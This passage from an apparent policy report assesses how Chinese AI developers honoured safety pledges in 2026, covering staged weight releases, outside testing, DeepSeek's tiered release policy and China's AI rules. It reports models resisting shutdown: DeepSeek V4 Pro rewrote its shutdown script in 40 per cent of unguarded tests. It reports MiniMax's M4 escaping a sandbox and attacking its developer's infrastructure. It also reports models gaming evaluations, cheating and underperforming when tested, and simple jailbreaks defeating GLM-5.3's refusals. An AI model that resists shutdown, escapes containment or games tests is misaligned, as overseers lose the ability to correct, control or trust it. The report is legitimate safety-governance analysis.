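| ExploitBench | Build attacks on V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete attack tasks, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

These are Zhipu's own numbers, but there is some reason to trust them. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent when CAISI ran ExploitBench separately, close to Zhipu's 24.4, although the two used somewhat different set-ups. The ExploitGym row is a looser comparison because the American figure comes from another source. The Italian IT firm noze points out in *GLM-5.3* that Zhipu ran that test only on its own model and two other Chinese ones.

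Zhipu could hardly deny that GLM-5.3 was a frontier model, at least for cyber risk, because it had announced that the model had the highest score in the world at finding flaws. The model was also close to the top in general ability. DeepLearning.AI reports that it scored 60 on one widely used index, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In a post that traeai quotes, Zhipu described its plan as a "staged approach to release". Selected security partners would examine the model in controlled settings, and everyone else would get the weights later. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported three kinds of safeguard: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model as it works, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher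 at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The article calls their work red-teaming, but the results it gives are 2,436 flaws that the model found in 269 software projects. These results show how useful the model is for finding flaws. They do not show whether its refusals hold up when somebody tries to misuse it, which a red team would normally want to know before a release.

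It is also unclear how independent the partners were. Zhipu began as a Tsinghua spin-out, and Tencent develops its own models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) judges outside testing against the EU code, which calls for qualified independent evaluators with adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The Seoul text calls for much less, and Zhipu mostly met its clause on outside involvement by naming its partners.

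According to noze, Zhipu released the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline. The accompanying model card documents the benchmarks unusually thoroughly. It records the settings, time limits and network restrictions for each one, and even the repairs Zhipu made to faulty anti-cheating checks, so another laboratory could repeat most of the tests. But it contains no results from tests of the safeguards, no findings from the security partners and no assessment of what might happen once anyone could download the model. Given how carefully Zhipu documented the benchmarks, the omission was probably deliberate.

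### Did the delay meet the Seoul duty?

Several parts of the release match the commitments Zhipu signed in 2024. The company looked for a severe risk before publishing the weights, brought in outsiders, added safeguards and told the public why it was waiting. As far as anyone outside the company could see, it had done none of this for GLM-5.2 two months earlier.

But signers of the Seoul Commitments agreed to set thresholds, and Zhipu set a release date instead. Before its partners had finished testing, it promised to release the weights in about two weeks, and it then released them early. It may well have been willing to wait longer if the tests had gone badly. But it never said what a bad result would be, so outsiders can't tell whether the model passed or would have been released on schedule whatever the partners found.

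A second problem with the safeguards, which the invented lab in the previous section also faced, is that screening, monitoring and the trusted access programme don't apply to anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model. Only the trained refusals come with that copy. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

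Later tests suggest that the refusals were weak even before anyone removed them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and gains if customers distrust Zhipu, so the comparison deserves some caution. But GLM-5.3's weights are public and any laboratory can repeat the attacks, so it would be risky for Anthropic to exaggerate.

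On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano and colleagues report. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its own test on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), published the same day, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks and, in separate exercises, broke its instructions. All of these results appeared after 25 August, too late to affect the decision to publish the model, though they could help defenders prepare.

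Zhipu was also already selling GLM-5.3 by subscription and through its API, at prices listed by DeepLearning.AI, while the weights were still on hold. Signers promised to assess a frontier model before deploying it, and selling access is deployment. Zhipu could reasonably argue that a hosted model with filters is less dangerous than open weights and needs a shorter assessment, but it published no assessment of either.

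The delay also doesn't seem to have covered GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters instead of 753 billion. DeepLearning.AI reported that Flash's weights were available while the main model's had yet to be released. By 2 September, according to noze, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times. Flash is probably less useful for cyberattacks because it is smaller, but Zhipu's card gives no cyber scores for it that would show how large the difference is.

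Zhipu did attach one lasting condition to the main model. The licence requires any company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Zhipu security review before using the model commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers. The condition applies to the largest cloud providers, which have their own security departments and are among the least likely to misuse the model. It doesn't apply to small criminal groups, and Flash's licence doesn't include it.

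The best argument for the delay is that it let people who maintain the affected software begin repairs before attackers had the same tool. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. But eleven days is a short time to make repairs. When Anthropic found similar abilities in Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it gave access only to vetted defenders. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and had months before an open model with comparable abilities appeared.

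Zhipu also defended publishing at all, writing that an open world "cannot have only open attack surfaces" and needs an open shield as well. A recent incident gives this argument some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because guardrails stopped American models from helping. DeepLearning.AI adds that fears about open models may be greater than the danger warrants. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, it never reached the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. But in Zhipu's own comparison on that test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, so the reassuring result for Kimi K3 does not easily extend to GLM-5.3.

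These are arguments about how much risk is acceptable, which Seoul signers promised to make in a safety framework. Zhipu instead made them in a post on launch day. The delay therefore resembles what the Seoul Commitments require but falls short of it, mainly because no published rule connected the tests to the decision.

### MiniMax holds back part of M4

MiniMax went further in December 2026, when it introduced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, restricted some of its capabilities in the public version and delayed releasing the weights. The company's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several encryption algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which relies on the *South China Morning Post*. Such algorithms are candidates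 that may never become standards, so the finding does not mean that M4 can decrypt bank traffic.

Ma relays the company's fuller list of what M4 did during tests and training. It broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks, and it found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. It also combined flaws to escape from a sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs), gain higher privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences as a result. Ma does not report whether testers told the model to attack the company's systems. If it did so unprompted, MiniMax would have had a warning about loss of control as well as misuse.

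MiniMax's disclosure of the attack on its own systems is moderately good evidence that it was looking for severe risks during training, which the Seoul text asks for "as appropriate", and that it was willing to report an embarrassing one. A company that wanted only good publicity might have left the attack out. MiniMax also has a head of safety who speaks in public, which is some evidence of compliance because signers promised to assign responsibility for this work.

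Two weeks earlier, MiniMax had been quite open about its work in the same field. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that an internal model helped find attacks on experimental encryption schemes. Publishing those attacks is fairly consistent with later restricting M4. Publishing an attack on an experimental scheme warns cryptographers not to adopt the scheme, and harms few people because few rely on it yet. But a model that can find new attacks could be used against schemes that people already rely on.

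MiniMax says it will give the restricted capabilities to a limited set of what Ma calls "compliant domestic research institutions". Ma does not explain what the institutions must comply with or who chooses them. The word "domestic" rules out CAISI, the British institute and every foreign university, so any check on MiniMax's judgment will come from inside China. The two governments that announced the Seoul Commitments cannot examine the abilities that MiniMax considered too dangerous for the public. The Seoul text permits this, because it lets each signer decide which parties to trust with such details.

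MiniMax's restriction is closer to the halting duty than Zhipu's delay in one respect, because it limits what people can do with the hosted model as well as who can download it. But like Zhipu, MiniMax has not tied its decision to a published threshold, so outsiders would have no standard by which to object if it lifted or kept the restriction.

The harder test for MiniMax will be how it handles M4's weights. Ma does not describe how MiniMax restricted the capabilities. If it used a filter or trained refusals, anyone with the weights could get around them, so MiniMax would have to remove the abilities or keep the weights private for the restriction to last. But its launch post places M4 at the frontier "of both Chinese and open-source models", and each month it delays releasing the weights weakens its position in that competition.

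That phrase also leaves room for the old excuse, because MiniMax does not claim to be at the frontier of all models. The excuse would be hard to believe from a company whose model breaks encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken before.

### 01.AI disappears from the comparisons

There is much less evidence about 01.AI. It has no framework, and it is missing from groups where a frontier developer would normally appear. It is not one of the Safety Index's eight companies. For GLM-5.3's model card, Zhipu chose rival Chinese models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Ma names MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as companies tightening their releases in late 2026.

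Any one of these absences could be an accident of selection, but together they suggest that 01.AI was no longer competing to build the most capable models. If so, most of its Seoul promises would no longer apply, because it would have no frontier model to assess, keep below a threshold or withhold from release. Its failure to publish a framework would still break a promise, but would have little effect on anybody's safety.

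The pledge has no procedure for signers that stop building frontier models, and it does not require them to announce that they have stopped. The British government's list therefore still includes three Chinese signers, although probably only two of them now build models that the pledge was meant to cover.

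## What have the signers of the Chinese industry pledge done since?

For almost two years after signing the AIIA Commitments, the companies did little that an outsider could check. They gave CAICT short accounts of their own practices, which no outsider is known to have verified, and published safety results for very few of their models. Some of the largest began to do more in late 2026. Tencent published the results of outside tests of a new model, Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, and DeepSeek wrote down the conditions under which it would publish weights. DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed of these steps, but how strictly DeepSeek reviews a model under it depends on what other companies have already released.

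### The disclosures of July 2025

In July 2025, seven months after the pledge appeared, 18 companies described their safety work for a public website on the commitments. CAICT counts 43 "typical practices" in these disclosures, covering safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The pledge began with 17 signers, so at least one of the 18 joined later. By January 2026 it had 22. The other four may have joined too late to take part, or may have had nothing they wanted to disclose.

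Forty-three practices is a modest total. The eighteen companies would have produced 108 if each had given one example for each of the pledge's six commitments. One entry can illustrate more than one commitment, but an average of 2.4 entries per company suggests that many signers gave no example for several commitments. The companies also chose what to describe, so a firm with a good emergency plan but no risk baseline could write about only the plan.

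CAICT describes no outside check of these entries and leaves verification for later. The closest thing to a check so far is CAICT's own model testing. According to ChinAI, CAICT released evaluations of fifteen models from three signers in the same month as the disclosures: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low and nine as medium, and presumably put the other two in a higher category. These tests can reveal a weak model, but not whether a company really red-teams before each update or has given its safety team any power.

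CAICT is also close to the companies. Its January 2026 report thanks four signers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their guidance and support. Such ties are normal for an industry body, but they make CAICT a less convincing auditor than an organisation with no stake in the pledge's success.

The report's examples of good practice show some of what signers were doing. China Mobile has internal guidelines on AI security risks. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform for faults that would let an intruder reach a database or use a service without permission. Tencent built a scanner that checks 30 software components used to run AI models, and Ant Group put filters around its financial assistant. These measures are useful and fit the pledge's promises on data and infrastructure, but none concerns a model that could help somebody make a weapon. CAICT turned to OpenAI's Preparedness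 Framework for criteria on frontier risk, which suggests that no signer had yet given it a comparable document.

CAICT also reports that large companies usually put AI safety inside one business department, which then struggles to coordinate engineers, lawyers and researchers elsewhere in the group. A company can therefore keep the promise to set up a specialised team, and list it on the website, without giving that team a say in whether to release a model.

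### Did DeepSeek stay out of a second round?

Commentators have disagreed about what happened next. On one account, DeepSeek signed in December 2024 but stayed out of a "second round" of commitments in 2025, which would suggest it was backing away. On the other, the second round was only a plan for further work, and no company had signed it yet.

The evidence favours the second account. The supposed second round of signing was the 2025 Framework, for which CAICT reports no company signatures. If Alibaba, Tencent and others had signed a new text at China's main AI conference, CAICT would have had good reason to report it. The phrase "signing companies" in the launch announcement may have caused the confusion, but it can refer to the companies that signed the original pledge.

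We therefore can't conclude anything about DeepSeek from its absence, because as far as anyone can tell no other developer's signature was there either. Those who reject the story also say that DeepSeek was one of the companies that disclosed their practices that July.

### How many models came with safety results?

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For each model, it searched for a published safety evaluation result that it could match to that specific model, then checked whether the result was available by launch.

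China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that researchers found safety test results for 31 of 857 models, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine models, or 1.1 per cent, had a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. For the remaining thirteen, companies had presumably published something about safety but no result for the model itself.

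Seven of the nine companies were original signers of the AIIA pledge: Alibaba, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. Moonshot and StepFun were not original signers. The overall totals combine both groups, so they don't show whether signers published more than non-signers, but they are enough to show that signers published little. Even if Moonshot and StepFun had released 200 of the models and published nothing about any of them, the seven signers would have had matching results for less than 5 per cent of their own models.

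The 3.6 per cent figure shouldn't be read as a rate of compliance. China Economic Review notes that companies may have tested many of the 813 models privately. The AIIA Commitments require signers to red-team a model before release but not specifically to publish the results, so a company could keep that promise without publishing them. It is harder to see how a company that publishes nothing could be keeping its promise to disclose safety measures and potential risks. But the count includes models released since 2021, and the pledge can't apply to those released before December 2024.

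Another problem is that the count appears to include many minor versions, since it averages 95 models per company. A developer may release one model in several sizes, and a test of the largest may tell users something about the others, but it would not count as a result for them. A fairer measure would cover only the main models each company has released since the pledge.

Results on that measure would probably be better, but still not good. The documentation for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 contained no tests of the model's safeguards. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 within weeks of signing the pledge and warned months later, in a paper in *Nature*, that the model was vulnerable to jailbreaks, as tech360.tv reported. A warning after release still helps users, but it comes too late to inform the decision to publish the weights. Of the 31 results that SemiAnalysis found, 22 also came after launch.

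### Tencent's system card and Alibaba's closed model

The count stopped in mid-September 2026, just before several signers changed their practice. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg opinion column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its new Hy4 model. According to Thorbecke, the card is the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks.

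Tencent did more than it had pledged. Signers of the AIIA pledge promise red-teaming by expert teams, which can consist entirely of employees, and disclosure through documents as slight as a service agreement. Tencent also did more than Zhipu, which had named outside partners for GLM-5.3 but published none of their findings on misuse. The length of Tencent's card, 81 pages, does not guarantee its quality, though. The evaluations' value depends on whether the outsiders could test Hy4 without its safeguards and whether they finished before Tencent released it, and Thorbecke addresses neither point. Publishing one card also does not commit Tencent to publishing one for its next model.

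Alibaba's change is harder to interpret. Thorbecke reports that the company introduced new guardrails for its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping the weights private is the surest way to protect a model's safeguards, but it also lets a company charge for access, and Alibaba sells cloud services. Unless Alibaba says what level of risk would keep a model closed, outsiders can't tell whether it made the decision for safety or commercial reasons.

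### An outside test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro

DeepSeek took a different step in the same weeks by paying Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, its flagship open-weight model, which it released on 13 August 2026.

The terms gave Concordia a fair amount of independence. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia alone was responsible for the testing and conclusions, DeepSeek neither checked nor altered them, and the two companies agreed beforehand on a fee that didn't depend on the outcome. Concordia also sells advice on AI safety and may hope for more work from Chinese developers. But it published at least one result that must have been unwelcome to DeepSeek, which is better evidence of independence than the contract.

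When Concordia tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro without added guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to switch it off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, according to Faisal's *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (2026). With DeepSeek's filters active, the rate fell to 12 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone running a downloaded copy.

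CAICT had earlier treated a much lower rate as worrying when it cited OpenAI's o3 for resisting shutdown in 7 of 100 tests. The figures aren't directly comparable because the testers used different set-ups. Concordia's researchers also stress that the behaviour appeared in scripted tests, not in live use. A model may rewrite a shutdown script simply to finish its task, which is less alarming than a wish to survive, but the person trying to switch it off would face the same problem.

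Shutdown was one part of a wider assessment that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia found that V4 Pro had only a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its developers, and that it was substantially safer than the version DeepSeek had released in April, according to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026). Concordia also warned that people with enough technical skill could undo those gains by altering the weights. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the model is safer and that its safeguards are easy to get around.

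A second group, Fangcun AI, had already found a similar weakness. In October, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that the group's tests found safety gaps in a DeepSeek model, including in its response to shutdown controls. This makes it less likely that Concordia's result was an accident of its test set-up.

All of these results are harder to interpret if the models recognised that they were being tested. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing an evaluation to noticing nearly as often as American ones. V4 Pro, which must have been the April version, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The 40 per cent figure would be too low if suspecting a test made the model behave better than it would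 in real use, and too high if the model treated the script as part of a game.

Concordia's report came out in late November, more than three months after DeepSeek published the weights, too late to inform that release, though it could inform the next one. The report does show a signer paying for public research on loss of control, a subject CAICT and its partners had dropped from the research commitment when they wrote the 2025 Framework.

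### How DeepSeek will decide whether to publish weights

About a week later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its twelve-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework for assessing and managing the risks of its models, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

DeepSeek starts with four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical or biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control (which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction). For each, the company plans to test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Testing what a model tends to do matters because a model that can deceive people may have little inclination to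 do it. V4 Pro's shutdown result is mainly about inclination, since editing a script is easy for a model that writes software.

The company then decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and paid service and whether to publish the weights, so it may approve the first and refuse the second. Any model whose weights it considers publishing must go through tests in all four areas without the safeguards that DeepSeek runs on its servers, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This addresses the weakness in Zhipu's safeguards on GLM-5.3, most of which did not come with a downloaded copy.

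These tests may still be too mild, because press accounts of the policy include no requirement that DeepSeek test a copy of the model retrained to remove its refusals. A model could pass because it refuses dangerous requests, and someone could retrain it to comply with them a week after release.

Next, DeepSeek compares the model in each risk area with both the strongest open-weight model available at the time and the frontier level among models that companies offer only through their own services. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek classifies each area separately instead of using an overall ranking. A model with mediocre general scores can therefore still face strict review if it is unusually good at, say, finding software flaws.

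| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, tests without server-side filters, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
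| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, with a written internal record |

A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek will not release the model. It can pause, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技.

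The approving body is a new AI science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the members come from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. Several of these departments have an interest in releasing models, and no outsider is guaranteed a seat. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them, which should make it somewhat harder for a manager with a launch deadline to play down a poor test result.

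Finally, the model card for each future release must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and give its reasons for publishing. Outsiders can check this requirement most easily, but they will have more trouble checking the judgment behind those reasons. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for top-tier models. Readers may therefore learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient, but not how wide it was.

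DeepSeek's policy is still considerably stronger than the AIIA text, which asks only for "appropriate" measures on open-source releases. In the hypothetical case above, the safety leader who wanted to hold back a model that wrote attack code could now cite a rule. The policy is also closer to the Seoul Commitments than the known practice of any of the three Chinese companies that signed them. It has red lines, an approval process and a promise to withhold a model. However, the reported promise concerns releases, while the Seoul signers also promised to stop development in the extreme case.

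### A bar that moves with rivals

Both boundaries between the tiers depend on comparisons rather than fixed levels of danger, so another company's release can lower the scrutiny a DeepSeek model receives.

Zhipu's figures for ExploitBench, a test in which models build attacks on a browser component, show how this could work. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and the best American model listed scored 78.0. Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber risk by this test alone and had a new model that scored 50. In early August 2026, with Kimi K3 as the open-weight reference, the model would have been in L2, and the committee would have had to approve it. By September Zhipu had published GLM-5.3's weights, and DeepSeek's model would have dropped to L1 even though it was just as able to attack a browser.

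The upper boundary moves in the same way. On these figures, a DeepSeek model that scored 78 would be in L3. If American companies reached 95 while open-weight models' scores stayed the same, the DeepSeek model would fall to L2. If somebody then released an open-weight model that scored 85, the DeepSeek model would fall to L1 and no longer need the committee. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment, so its real decisions will be less mechanical, but the effect would be in the same direction.

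The case for measuring risk this way is sensible. A criminal who can already download GLM-5.3 gains little from a weaker model, so withholding that model would deprive researchers and defenders of it for almost no benefit. DeepSeek gives weight to the benefits of release, arguing that open weights let defenders run models on their own machines and let others build safety tools.

But a weaker model can still add to the danger if it is cheaper to run or if its refusals are easier to remove. In the first weeks after Zhipu released GLM-5.3, people downloaded its smaller version more than four times as often as the main one. The comparison also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone who uses such a rule. If Zhipu publishes a model after eleven days of testing, DeepSeek can treat that model as the new baseline without asking whether Zhipu should have published it. The red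 lines could correct for this because they concern risk itself rather than a rival's position, but the red-line analysis applies only from L2 upwards.

This matters a lot for a company behind the leaders, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows. Concordia rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested, according to *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the Swedish site Techkoll. If DeepSeek reached the same view under its new policy, V4 Pro would be in L1 throughout. The model would still have to go through a safety assessment, where it might run into trouble because it rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of unguarded tests. But DeepSeek could publish its weights without asking the company's ethics committee.

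The strictest conditions will therefore apply mainly if DeepSeek catches up with the closed American models, which is also when it would lose the most attention and customers by withholding the weights. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably enforce their own safety rules once those rules conflict with commercial interests. The first public evidence should come with DeepSeek's next open-weight release, when the company has to explain in the model card which risks it tested and why it decided to publish.

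## Is it the pledges, the law or the market that changes behaviour?

The pledges explain little about when companies changed their behaviour. Most visible changes date from August 2026 onwards, almost twenty months after companies signed the AIIA Commitments. By then models had become much better at attacking software, and China's leaders were talking publicly about keeping AI under human control. Moonshot, which did not originally sign either pledge, changed its practice in the same months. Chinese law has shaped how some companies organise safety work, but binding rules deal mainly with what chatbots say and with the ethics of research projects. Commercial pressure works in both directions, because companies that worry about misuse also win users by publishing their models' weights.

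### Registration tests what a chatbot says

China has had binding rules for public chatbots since August 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to assess the service's security and register it, and in practice it must do both before launch. If the company breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, officials can suspend the service.

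The tests come largely from a technical document that National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body under the CAC, published in February 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

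In the same document, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models helping with malware or with biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. A model could therefore pass even if it writes working attack code, and could fail for giving a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

Registration also applies only to services. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab that only publishes weights can stay outside them. Zhipu and DeepSeek have to register because they run chatbots, but that doesn't oblige them to test downloaded copies of their models without the filters. Researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba have examined the system. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* reports that it remains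 opaque for developers and that its open-source exemptions could create risks if nobody monitors them.

The system probably prepared companies for the pledges. Since 2023 every developer with a public chatbot has needed people to write test questions, screen training data and check what the model refuses. When companies signed the AIIA Commitments, which include specialised teams and red-teaming, many must already have had both in some form.

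### Ethics committees become compulsory

On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued binding measures on the ethics of AI research. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, explained them in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead. An organisation may use an outside service centre for a review instead of its own committee. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts, and the same centre cannot do both reviews. A draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

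In principle these measures go further than registration, because a committee could stop a project before anyone trains a model, but it is less clear that a committee would do so over a severe risk. China's general rules on science ethics, in force since December 2023, already required expert re-review of three kinds of AI work: systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings where people could get hurt. A language model that finds software flaws doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Official explanations have also stressed other dangers. *防风险，AI要有伦理边界* (王, 2026), an article in the official magazine *Banyuetan*, gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as examples of growing ethical risk.

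Officials are still working out how to apply the measures. The ministry started a pilot programme for ethics review in May, according to 新华社's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026), and 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported that it was still organising trials in several cities in late August. CAICT plans to help write the supporting standards, which will cover how to assess ethical risk, run a committee and train reviewers, and it may also open its own review centre. Because CAICT also looks after the voluntary pledge, when a signer improves its procedures after talking to the institute, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the pledge or the binding measures were the reason.

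### Official warnings about loss of control

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and it covered loss of control before the 2026 edition. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 edition said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Framework 2.0, in 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

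TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete. It describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep running after being ordered to stop, models that deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of their test environment into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 published it about ten weeks before Concordia AI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during testing. The committee also warns that agents may start cyberattacks on their own to complete a legitimate task, and that AI's growing ability to improve itself could outpace human control. It adds that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

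None of this binds a company. The framework still calls innovation the top priority, and on catastrophic risk it proposes only research into rules that countries might agree on. Its declared purpose, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), is to build consensus and improve the ability to deal with risk. But companies can learn from such a framework what to expect. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Framework 2.0 as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps of regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, also on Framework 2.0, observes that the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding law since its rules on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

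Standards may come sooner than a law. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, led by the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory with a CAICT official among the vice-chairs. AI Safety in China lists TC260's priorities for the year, which include agents, guardrails, personal data and emotional companions, but not thresholds for severe risk. CAICT wrote in the preface to its January 2026 report that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action. Any industry standard would be a recommendation under China's standardisation law, unless a regulation later required companies to follow it.

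A general AI law is further off. A senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. An expert proposal from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have developers manage extreme risks throughout a model's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But two articles in state media in April argued against a comprehensive law, one of them because conditions were not ripe. The government has so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. Its revision of the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China.

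| Instrument | What it covers | Legal force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Registration and testing of public services | Binding | Mentioned in the technical document, but not tested |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Committee review of AI projects | Binding; details still to come | Possible, through the extra review of high-risk projects |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Finding, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents | Official guidelines | Partly, as "operational loss of control" |
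| Frameworks 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | Lists of risks and countermeasures | Guidance | Yes |
| CAICT's planned standards | Assessing ethical risk and running a committee | None yet; normally recommendations | Unclear |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | General support for AI development and safety | Law, but no new duties for AI developers | No |
| General AI law | Still under research | None | Yes, in some scholars' proposals |

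No instrument in the table sets a level of severe risk at which a developer must withhold a model. Zhipu did more than these rules required when it waited eleven days to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

### Customers, investors and the risk of being attacked

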